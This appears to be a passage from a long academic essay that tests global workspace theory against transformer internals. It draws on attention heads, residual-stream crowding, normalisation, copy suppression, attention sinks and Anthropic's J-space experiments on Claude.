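Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, come close to accepting the reply. They turn the theory into six markers and rate systems on each. They rate the basic transformer "partial" on coordinated selection, with low confidence, because attention weights influence what enters the stream. They add that this selection is soft and spread out, with no distinct coordinator that suppresses whatever is not selected. They rate it "weak" on limited capacity, with high confidence, because no rule restricts entry to a set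 number of items.

Even "partial" seems generous, because Tait and colleagues define selection so that unselected candidates cannot reach comparable influence in the same cycle. In standard multi-head attention, a source that loses in one head may still reach comparable influence through another head in the same layer.

Butlin and colleagues contrast the softmax's graded weighting with ignition. They also note that the changes in neural activity that accompany attention in the brain are often thought to depend on feedback from higher areas. Self-attention computes its weights from inputs that are all present at once.

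### Compression and crowding

In their case study, Butlin and colleagues reject the residual stream as a workspace because of its width and the one-way flow of information. Neither objection depends on the heads' outputs being added, since an engineer could narrow the stream and feed its contents back to the first layer while the network still added every write. Chandaria and colleagues, however, count the missing competition as a separate fault. They say self-attention also lacks a bottleneck that forces selection, attention that shifts over time, and a model of attention that feeds back to influence it.

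Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, share the doubts about width and one-way flow, but also give a point against them. Attention heads compress information into subspaces of the residual stream, and all later layers can read those subspaces, though only within a single pass. A subspace is a set of directions within the stream, so a head can use only a small part of the stream's capacity. They conclude from this mainly that firm verdicts are hard to reach.

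Each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B compresses what it reads, taking in a stream of 4,096 numbers and producing a result of 128. But global workspace theory requires a bottleneck that the specialists share. The 32 heads in a layer each have their own narrow channel, so they don't compete for any of them.

Separate subspaces also make competition less necessary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, heads can write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact. A later layer can then separate their writes, as the two-number stream shows. Suppose B's result is 100 instead of 1, so that B writes (300, −100) and the total is (302, −96). A later head that computes the first number plus three times the second gets 302 − 288 = 14, the same as it would get from A's write alone (2 + 12 = 14). B's write is far larger than A's but doesn't affect this reading, at least until normalisation rescales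 the total.

This works only while the stream has enough dimensions to keep the heads' writes separate. If a third head writes (5, 5), the writes interfere and the same reading comes to 34. No other reading will help, because in two dimensions any reading that ignores both B and the third head ignores everything.

In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 heads together produce 4,096 numbers per position, exactly the width of the residual stream. Over all 32 layers, the heads produce 131,072. Elhage and colleagues note that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier feed-forward blocks have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream therefore has limited capacity as Butlin and colleagues define it, because it holds less than the components together produce, even though it is as wide as the input.

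The residual stream has no mechanism for selecting among head outputs when space is short. When several people talk on one telephone line, each becomes harder to understand, but every voice is still transmitted. Crowding in the stream similarly makes each head's output harder to recover without excluding any of them. A network could therefore benefit from learning some form of selection, but whether trained networks do so depends on their weights and can't be determined from the fact that head outputs are added.

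### Heads may be the wrong specialists

The argument so far has treated each head as one specialist. But engineers choose the number of heads before training, and a head need not end up with exactly one job. Some have several. "Successor" heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also help with acronyms and copying. Many other heads have no known job. One attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90 per cent of them.

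He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite these examples as evidence that the real units of attention overlap within heads and spread across them. To find these units, they trained a replacement for each attention layer of two language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, each replacement has about 32,000 small units instead of 32 heads. Each unit writes in a single direction, and only 128 are active at any position. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads. One, which helps to predict a repeated "you", was divided almost equally between two heads. Other functions are carried out mostly by one head.

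Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result with a different method. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, so that only a few parts mattered for any given input. The parts in attention layers had recognisable roles, such as detecting "it" followed by a form of "to be", and typically spanned several heads.

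If these units are the specialists, the fact that heads do not compete does not show that the specialists don't. But the units do not compete when they write to the residual stream either. A unit spread over two heads writes part of each head's output, and all the parts are still added together.

An arithmetic example from He and colleagues shows why adding every head's output might be useful. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. If the units competed and only the strongest one's output got through, the final position would receive too little information to identify 36 and compute the sum.

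The units in the replacement layers do compete, because the layers rank them by activation and keep only the top 128. He et al. imposed this limit to make the units easier to interpret. Llama's original layer has no such step, so the competition in the replacement layers is not evidence of competition in Llama.

Two units in a standard transformer can compete if they share a head, because every unit in a head must use the same set of attention weights. If one unit carries a value of 3 from the first position and another carries the same value from the second, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 make them deliver about 2.0 and 0.7. When the second position's score rises to 3, they deliver about 0.8 and 2.1, so the second unit gains at the first's expense before either writes to the residual stream. This follows from the arithmetic of softmax, but how often it matters in a trained model is an empirical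 question. A unit that also occupies a second head can deliver its value through that head too.

The specialists might also be much larger than heads. In the language agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sketch, the modules and the competition between their contents lie outside the language model, so it makes no difference whether the heads inside the model add or compete. Tait and colleagues rate this design "strong" on all six markers, but they caution that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deliberately built the theory into it, as did the designers of the other four systems they rate. A success at this level would show that the agent has a workspace, but not whether the transformer inside it has one.

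A third possibility is that training creates specialists and a workspace that do not match any component in the architecture diagram. Dehaene and Naccache observe that a transformer starts out with no separation between modules and workspace, and they think this separation appears in Claude during training. Chandaria and colleagues cite a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that found a related change in the heads of several model families. After training, heads in the middle layers jointly carried information that could not be traced to individual heads. Untrained models had no such core, and disabling it in trained models did disproportionate damage. The three units that together identify 36 illustrate on a small scale how outputs can jointly carry information when they are only added. The study's finding is evidence that heads cooperate, but a workspace also requires some information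 to be kept out.

### The five questions

The answers differ for the contest inside a head and for the heads themselves.

| Question | Positions within a head | Heads within a layer |
|---|---|---|
| What are the rivals? | Positions in the text | None, though heads are the obvious candidates for specialists |
| Does one's gain reduce another's share? | Yes, because the weights sum to one | No |
| Is the choice made on finished outputs? | Yes, but by key rather than by value | There is no choice; every finished output goes in |
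| Is the loser kept out? | No, only made smaller | There is no loser |
| Does the choice depend on what the workspace holds? | Yes, through the queries and keys | There is no choice to affect |

A head computes a value at every position, including those that will get almost no weight. The losing positions are therefore processed too, which is consistent with global workspace theory. But the head uses each position's key to decide its weight, without taking the value into account.

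The fifth answer is the most favourable to the transformer. Suppose a sentence mentions a bank and a river, and earlier layers have written "riverside" into the stream at the position of "bank". A later head computes its query from that stream, so it may give most of its weight to "river", whereas it would have favoured "loan" if the stream had contained "lender". Earlier results therefore help determine what information each head gathers next. They can also change a head's output, but the layer adds that output to the stream whatever it contains.

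## Indirect rivalry: normalisation, opposed heads and heads that write nothing

Every head's write is added to the residual stream, but other writes can dilute it, overlap with it or cancel it, which affects how much of it later layers can use. Some heads also write almost nothing, although the sum would have included whatever they produced. These effects occur in ordinary transformers, so the competition that global workspace theory requires might be present even though no step compares one head with another.

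### Normalisation

Suppose the stream at some position is empty, and one head writes (3, 0) while another writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Normalisation then rescales a copy of the stream to a standard length for the next block. If that length is 1, the block reads (0.6, 0.8). Without the second head's write, it would have read (1, 0). The first head wrote the same vector in both cases, but the second head's write reduced the first component the block reads from 1 to 0.6. If the second head had written (0, 40) instead, that component would have fallen to about 0.07.

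Normalisation also affects the earlier example in which a later head adds the first number to three times the second. That sum recovered 14 from A's write, whether B wrote (3, −1) or (300, −100). Once the stream is rescaled to length 1, the sum is 2.4 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this dilution in reverse. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the change in the model's score, or logit, for the correct next token. The logit often fell by less than the head had contributed. One reason was that the stream became shorter without the head's write, so the final normalisation divided everything else by a smaller number:

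change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

S is the divisor before the replacement, and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, its replacement contributes nothing, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation divisor fell on about 91 per cent of those tokens. Across several models, this effect made up for very roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. They consider it a side effect of the arithmetic.

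One head's write can therefore reduce what later layers read of another's, but a write that cancels part of the stream has the opposite effect. In the first example, a third head writing (0, −4) would shorten the stream and restore the first head's component to 1.

The stream also tends to grow with depth, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the squared lengths add up, so after 64 layers the stream has a length of about √64 = 8. A new write would need a similar length to overwrite what is there. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the layers' writes in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems. Relative to the stream, they became much smaller around the middle of the network and grew again only in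 the last few layers.

This resembles the attentional blink, in which a target already in the workspace keeps out a later one. But the order of addition doesn't change the sum, so by the last layer two writes of equal length have equal shares, even if one came from layer 2 and the other from layer 60. The early write's advantage is that the layers in between could read it while the stream was still short.

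### Why shrinking everything picks no winner

Neuroscientists use similar arithmetic, called divisive normalisation, to explain competition in the brain. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* compares it to normalising the length of a vector. According to *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex*, it can regulate the relative strength of representations that compete for visual awareness.

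Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, calculate a visual neuron's response roughly as follows:

response = drive / (pooled drive + constant)

The drive is the response that the stimulus would produce without suppression or attention, and the pool combines the drives of many neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a drive of 10, the pool adds them, and the constant is 5. Each response is then 10/(10 + 10 + 5) = 0.4, so division has lowered both equally.

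In this model, attention changes the neurons' relative responses by multiplying some drives before the division. Doubling the first neuron's drive raises its response to 20/35, or about 0.57, and lowers the second neuron's to 10/35, or about 0.29.

A standard transformer has the division but not the selective boost that comes before it. The two heads wrote 3 and 4, and the next block read 0.6 and 0.8, in the same ratio. Normalisation shrinks both heads' writes by the same factor, so it can't turn a slight lead into a larger one, whereas the feedback in models of ignition does.

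In the brain, divisive normalisation can sometimes produce a winner if the normalisation pool is selective. Bao and Tsao (2018, *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*) recorded from cells in a face-selective area while monkeys viewed a face and another object together. They modelled each cell's response as a weighted average of its responses to the two pictures alone, so a face weight of 1 meant the cell responded as if the object were absent. When the face was in the half of the visual field opposite the recorded side of the brain and the object was in the other half, the median face weight stayed between 0.84 and 0.96 at all five contrast levels. When the positions were swapped, it rose from 0.21 to 0.78 as the face's contrast increased relative to the object's.

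Bao and Tsao attribute the near-exclusion of the object to which cells are in the normalisation pool. The pool consists of neighbouring cells that also prefer faces, so an object adds little to the divisor. A transformer divides by the length of the whole stream, in which every direction counts equally, so the divisor for any content includes its rivals at full weight.

Reynolds and Heeger's model also applies a threshold after the division, which sets weak responses to zero. A unit in a transformer's feed-forward block can work similarly. If it responds only to values above 0.8, it would respond to the first head's component at 1 but not at 0.6. Normalisation could therefore keep a content from influencing one unit while others still responded to it. This partial loss of influence is closer to Dennett's graded fame than to exclusion from a workspace.

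An experiment suggests that language models can do without this coupling between writes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each change. On filtered test text, the prediction loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model with normalisation.

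Making the divisor constant removed a substantial coupling between heads. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of each head's direct effect that ignored changes in the divisor were wrong by 49 per cent on average. With a constant divisor, the error was zero. This form of rivalry contributes little to performance in GPT-2. The largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so newer models might depend more on normalisation.

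Under normalisation, every write in the stream competes for a share of what a layer reads, whether it came from a head, a feed-forward block or the original token. The division happens after these writes have been added, and it excludes none of them. The stream's existing contents affect the size of the divisor but don't select a winner. Each layer rescales only a copy, so the stream keeps every write at full size.

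### Interference between features

Even without normalisation, the stream has limited room. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this word is a name". If a network has more features than the stream has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can read the first feature by taking the first number in the stream. When only the first feature is active, the reading is 1. When the second is active too, the reading falls to 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel and the reading is 0, even though the network has written all three.

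Crowding is much milder in a wide stream. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64. With 100 other features active at equal strength, the random errors add up to about √100/64, or 0.16. With 1,000, they reach about 0.49, roughly half the signal. The stream can therefore store many possible features, provided few are active at once.

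Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studied the same kind of crowding in queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. In Adler's task, an attention layer must find which items in a text are linked. The total width of the keys must grow roughly with the number of links divided by the width of the item vectors. Splitting a fixed total key width among more heads lets the layer handle more links, because each head handles fewer links and they interfere less. This helps even when each item has only one link.

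In Adler's experiments, performance improved suddenly once the keys were wide enough. The improvement appears between networks with different key widths, not within a single network as it processes a text, so it isn't ignition. Adler's simpler model takes the highest score that any head gives to a link, which makes heads compete in a way that standard heads don't. But more heads also helped when Adler used ordinary softmax attention and added the heads' results.

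Here the contents themselves compete, which fits global workspace theory, but strengthening one doesn't always weaken another. If two features' directions overlap positively, activating either feature raises the reading of the other. The overlap also affects writes that have already been made, and doesn't select among them. Whether a feature is readable depends on which others are active, but, as with the heads' writes, none is kept out of the residual stream.

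### Copy suppression

Some heads write against a prediction that earlier layers have added to the stream. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head, L10H7, in the 12-layer model GPT-2 Small. The name means layer 10, head 7, counting from zero.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7's query then matches the key at "love", so the head attends strongly to that position and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love".

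Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" has 4. If we consider only these two words, softmax gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. If L10H7 lowers the logit for "love" to 3, the percentages swap and "war" becomes the more likely word, even though L10H7 did not raise the logit for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the head's weights and on ordinary text. They simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary separately. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. They didn't establish what determines how strongly the head acts in different contexts.

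If a suppressing head exactly cancelled an earlier write, it would remove that content from the stream, and later layers could no longer read it. But only one attention layer follows L10H7, and most of the head's effect on prediction loss comes through its direct path to the output, so it mainly changes which word the model will produce.

### A remembered fact against the prompt

The same head also matters when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. Across 10,000 prompts, it gave the false answer from the prompt a higher probability than the true one about 96 per cent of the time.

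Several heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the false answer's logit relative to the true one's. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70 per cent of the heads' total effect in the other direction. These two mostly attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than retrieving "Apple". The contest is therefore largely between copying and copy suppression, though it looks like one between memory and context.

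Disabling these two heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying the weight that each gave to the false answer by five raised the share from 4 to 50 per cent. Ortu and colleagues made that change after the softmax, so the weights on the other positions did not change.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, but found limits. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. On a corrected set, strengthening the two heads still raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

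The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, instead of repeating the sentence, about half of GPT-2 Small's answers were true without any change to the heads. Strengthening the heads then nearly eliminated the false answers, but true ones didn't always replace them. For more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts, the model produced a word that was neither.

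The two heads were also less effective outside a few subjects. Many prompts were about products whose names include the company's, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so the true answer was already in the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Llama may use more heads to choose between the answers, or their method may have missed the heads responsible.

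In these experiments, the rivals are candidate words, and heads add to or subtract from their logits. The suppressing heads respond both to finished writes and to what the stream holds, as global workspace theory would require. But lowering one word's logit raises the other words' probabilities only in the softmax over the vocabulary, after the last layer. Until then, the stream can carry support for both words.

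The model does exclude the losing words in the end, because it outputs one token at a time. Like the short-term memory of the Conscious Turing Machine, the text receives one winner at a time, which later processing can use. But the contest between "Google" and "Apple" only determines which word the model outputs next, not which of them can enter the stream while the model computes the answer.

### Backup heads

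A closer case of rivalry between heads occurs when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary then gives something to someone. The next word should be "John", and heads called name movers copy it to the output. McDougall and colleagues found that when they disabled the name movers, backup heads in later layers attended more to "John" and helped to copy it. Normally, what the name movers write causes the backup heads to attend less to the name.

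One head's success therefore acts through the stream to reduce another's contribution. Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible reason, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer reduces the remaining error in the current prediction, so once an early head has done a job, later heads have less to correct. They also note that heads that do basic jobs, such as finding the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against the hypothesis as a general account.

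In global workspace theory, a losing specialist produces a finished result that fails to enter the workspace. A backup head instead attends elsewhere and produces something different. The name movers and the backup heads would both write "John", so the same content enters whichever of them copies it. They compete over which head writes the name, whereas the theory requires competition between different contents.

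Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output to its own input. Some heads then contributed more strongly to the same prediction, while others contributed less. Ignition needs the stronger response, but the researchers had to create the feedback loop themselves.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must put weight on at least one position. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, even if that token has little to do with the rest of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

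A head can write almost nothing by attending to a sink, because the sink's value is often close to zero. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.98 to a first token with a value of 0, and splits the remaining 0.02 among positions with a value of 3. Its output is 0.06, compared with 3 if it had given all its weight to those other positions.

The first token is convenient for this purpose because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token receives no information from other tokens, so it can have the same role whatever text follows.

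*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text and changes the stream very little. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable in a simplified version of this task, where a single attention layer must respond to a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. A softmax layer can bring its error towards zero only by putting nearly all its weight on a sink wherever the trigger is absent. A layer that uses a function allowing all the weights to be zero can solve the task without a sink.

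Another way to avoid sinks is to add 1 to the total by which softmax divides. If a head has three positions with scores of −4, their exponentials are about 0.018 each. Ordinary softmax would still give each position a third of the weight, but the changed version gives all three together only about 5 per cent. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this change reduced attention to the first token from 65 to 3.3 per cent. Gates on the heads can serve the same purpose.

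A high weight on the first token doesn't prove that a head is inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with near-zero values from "broadcast" sinks, whose values carry content to many positions. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that first-token attention was not a sufficient test of inactivity across model families. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the model had a learned sink, some heads used it in place of the first token, while others continued to use the first token.

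In an attention sink, positions compete within one head, and the sink position wins. No other head's scores enter that softmax, so a head that writes almost nothing has not lost to another head. It also has no substantial result that could have entered the stream. The stream's existing contents can affect the outcome through the head's query and keys, but any number of heads in a layer, from none to all, could use a sink at once.

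When a head writes almost nothing, other writes may still be larger after normalisation. If the second head in the first example had used a sink and written (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 4), the next block would have read almost 1 for the first head's component instead of 0.6. This increase would have come from the second head's inactivity, which the first head would not have caused.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses the weight on the first token to estimate how active each head is. Its title likens attention layers with sinks to a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router ranks many units against one another and activates only a few. Sinks can also leave only some heads active for a given token, but nothing ranks the heads or limits how many are active. A layer might have eight active heads for one token and thirty for the next.

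## The J-space in Claude: competition between contents

In an ordinary transformer, one head can write to the residual stream without limiting how much another head can write. However, accounts of global workspace theory often describe competition between contents, and a single content can come from several heads. Contents might therefore compete inside the stream, after the heads have written to it.

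The best evidence of competition between contents comes from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a small part of the residual stream, which it calls the J-space, has several properties of a global workspace. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

Changing the residual stream at one position in a middle layer also changes the final-layer stream at that position and those after it, because the later layers carry the change forward. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a matrix called a Jacobian gives the effect of a change in any direction.

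A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects what the model does with a content in that prompt. To find out what a content disposes the model to say in general, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts, separately for each layer:

J = average of (change in the final-layer stream ÷ small change in the stream at this layer)

Multiplying a stream by J estimates what its contents would add to the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into words:

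readout = softmax(U × normalised(J × stream))

The model uses the matrix U to score every token in its vocabulary. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, reads out a ranked list of tokens. For example, when Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the stream, its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can produce almost any state of the stream. The J-space contains only the states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights.

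For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "dog" with the vector (1, 0) and "sea" with (0.6, 0.8). If a state may use only one vector, the J-space consists of two lines starting at zero and extending outwards. The state (1, 1) is on neither line. Its J-space component is the nearest point on them, (0.84, 1.12), which is on the "sea" line. The remainder, (0.16, −0.12), lies outside the J-space.

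A head's write can lie partly along J-lens vectors and partly in other directions, and the model adds all of it to the residual stream. The J-space is therefore not a separate store with its own input.

### What gets in

Gurnee and colleagues give layer numbers as percentages of the network's depth. Before about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract contents such as "spider". In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. The researchers treat the middle range as the workspace.

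To measure how much the J-space holds, researchers rebuilt each state from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until another helped no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, the median state took about 25 vectors. These vectors accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the residual stream, beyond what random directions could explain.

This small part strongly influences reasoning. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 90 questions with an unstated middle step, they split their estimate of the middle concept into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space component fixed.

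The same content can also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the intended answer at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked best, while number-word swaps never worked at normal strength.

Much of what Claude computes stays out of the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the lines correctly, but the character count did not appear in the readout. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout and Claude answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65, but the same change did not move the line break in the continuation task.

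This result fits the workspace picture better than an attention sink does, because the model computes and uses the count, yet the count stays out of the J-space. But the experiment doesn't show that another content took its place. The count may stay out because the task doesn't require it there, which would be selection without competition.

Another experiment comes closer to a choice between candidates. Claude read that its last choice had been A and that the result had made it happy or sad, then had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the result appeared strongly in the readout. Swapping the strategies in the J-space reversed Claude's choice.

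Instructions also affect what enters the J-space, though imperfectly. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared near the top of its readout. Calling a concept irrelevant made it appear less often, but telling the model not to think about it made little difference compared with just mentioning it. This resembles attention's imperfect control in Baars's account.

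### Old words and new words

To see whether contents displace one another, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer.

When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read were present in the J-space at a time, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When the words came from one category, such as animals, almost the whole list was present after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. The researchers think Claude was representing the category, using the vectors for many of its members, and it probably wasn't remembering 80 separate animals.

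They then changed the category partway through. After eight animals and a single colour, colour words dominated the readout and most of the animals had disappeared from it. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. A word could therefore last for many tokens until a new category arrived, so the amount of text that followed it doesn't alone explain why it disappeared.

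The result fits a workspace that holds one coherent content at a time, but the measure exaggerates the competition. A word can drop out of the top 25 without getting any weaker. Suppose "shark" ranks tenth with a score of 5. If thirty colour words rise from below it to a score of 6, "shark" falls to fortieth, although its score is unchanged. The researchers found the same pattern with other cut-offs, but every cut-off in a ranking has this problem. Measuring the strength of the old words directly would show whether they weaken.

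Each comma has its own residual stream, so the colours don't erase the animals from the streams at earlier commas, and later heads can still retrieve them. The colours only reduce how much animal content reaches the new position. In the attentional blink, by contrast, the first target keeps the second out of a workspace that both need. Here the newer content displaces the older, which remains available at earlier positions.

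### A blend of two countries

A test within a single position avoids this complication. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. A token enters the network as a vector called an embedding, so they could mix two embeddings in any proportion:

blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured the residual stream's position on the line from its state for pure B (0) to its state for pure A (1).

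In the early layers, the position on this line roughly followed the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. Even for the most ambiguous blend of each pair, the states in the middle layers clustered at the two ends, with few in between.

This looks much more like ignition than the graded weights of softmax. It also resembles binocular rivalry, since two incompatible contents arrive at the same place and one prevails. The sharpening took place mainly between layers 21 and 42. The rest of the stream also sharpened, somewhat later and less cleanly than the J-space.

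The design doesn't rule out that each country enters the J-space independently of the other. The two proportions add up to 1, so strengthening A always weakens B before the network does anything. If each country needed a proportion of at least 0.5 to enter, a blend of 0.6 A and 0.4 B would let in A and keep out B without any competition between them.

However, independent thresholds would have to match closely to give this result. If both were 0.6, neither country would enter the J-space at an even blend, and if both were 0.4, both would. The clustering at the two ends therefore favours real competition. A direct test would vary the two strengths separately, for example by holding B at 0.5 while raising A from 0.3 to 0.7, to see whether B's component shrinks.

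Human experiments also differ from these results because a person can see a faint stimulus on one trial and miss the identical stimulus on the next. A transformer's forward pass involves no random choice, so the different outcomes here came from different sentences and country pairs. Repeating one prompt with a little random noise would make a closer comparison.

### Two tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also had Claude copy a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts (citrus fruits and farm animals) or a concept and a calculation (citrus fruits and 3² − 2). They then checked how often both contents were in the top ten at the same token.

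| Pair | Chance that the second content is present when the first is | Same figure when the two come from separate prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but the concept and the answer almost never did. For example, citrus words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly", and the answer, seven, appeared at "on".

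Both rows use the same ranking, so the limited number of places in the top ten can't by itself explain why only the second pair separates. It might still contribute if nearby numbers rise in the ranking along with the answer and fill those places. A more interesting possibility is that calculating uses something that holding a concept doesn't. Competition would then depend on what the model is doing with a content as well as on the content itself.

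The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95 per cent of trials when Claude had only the sum to do, and in 72 per cent when it also had a concept to hold, a modest drop. Because Claude has many tokens, two contents that exclude each other at one token can alternate, as the pictures do in binocular rivalry.

### Broadcast heads

Attention heads carry J-space contents from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in this. For each head, they measured how strongly its learned matrices pass on J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and whether a word's vector comes out resembling that word more than others. They called the top 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads".

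They then set the output of these heads to zero and, as a control, did the same to equally large random sets of heads from the same layers. On ordinary text, at the worst-affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words remained without the broadcast heads, compared with 86 per cent in the control. Claude's top-ranked next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent in the control, so the heads matter more to what is in the J-space than to routine prediction.

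The broadcast heads also matter for report. The researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the residual stream while Claude read a message. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. Disabling the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads caused no such drop.

The researchers selected each of these heads separately by its weights, so the heads need not compete. The experiment shows that the contents depend on heads to carry them, but it didn't test whether strengthening one head weakens another.

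### How added writes could produce a winner

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so what follows is an inference about what the architecture allows.

Suppose heads 1 and 2 write 0.3 and 0.2 in the direction of content A, and head 3 writes 0.4 in the direction of content B. The stream now holds 0.5 of A and 0.4 of B. The feed-forward block that comes next can apply the rule from the earlier toy calculation, in which each content's new strength is twice its old strength minus its rival's, kept between 0 and 1. To do so, it would add this to A:

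change in A = R(2a − b) − R(2a − b − 1) − R(a)

Here *a* and *b* are the current strengths, and R turns negative numbers into zero, as units in many feed-forward blocks do. The same formula with *a* and *b* swapped gives the change in B, so six units are enough. If three successive layers have such a block, and we ignore normalisation and any further writes, A rises to 1 and B falls to 0, as in that calculation.

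Every step is an addition, but B ends at zero because the blocks add negative amounts that cancel it. The successive layers take the place of feedback in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network without feedback can reproduce as many steps of a network with feedback as it has layers.

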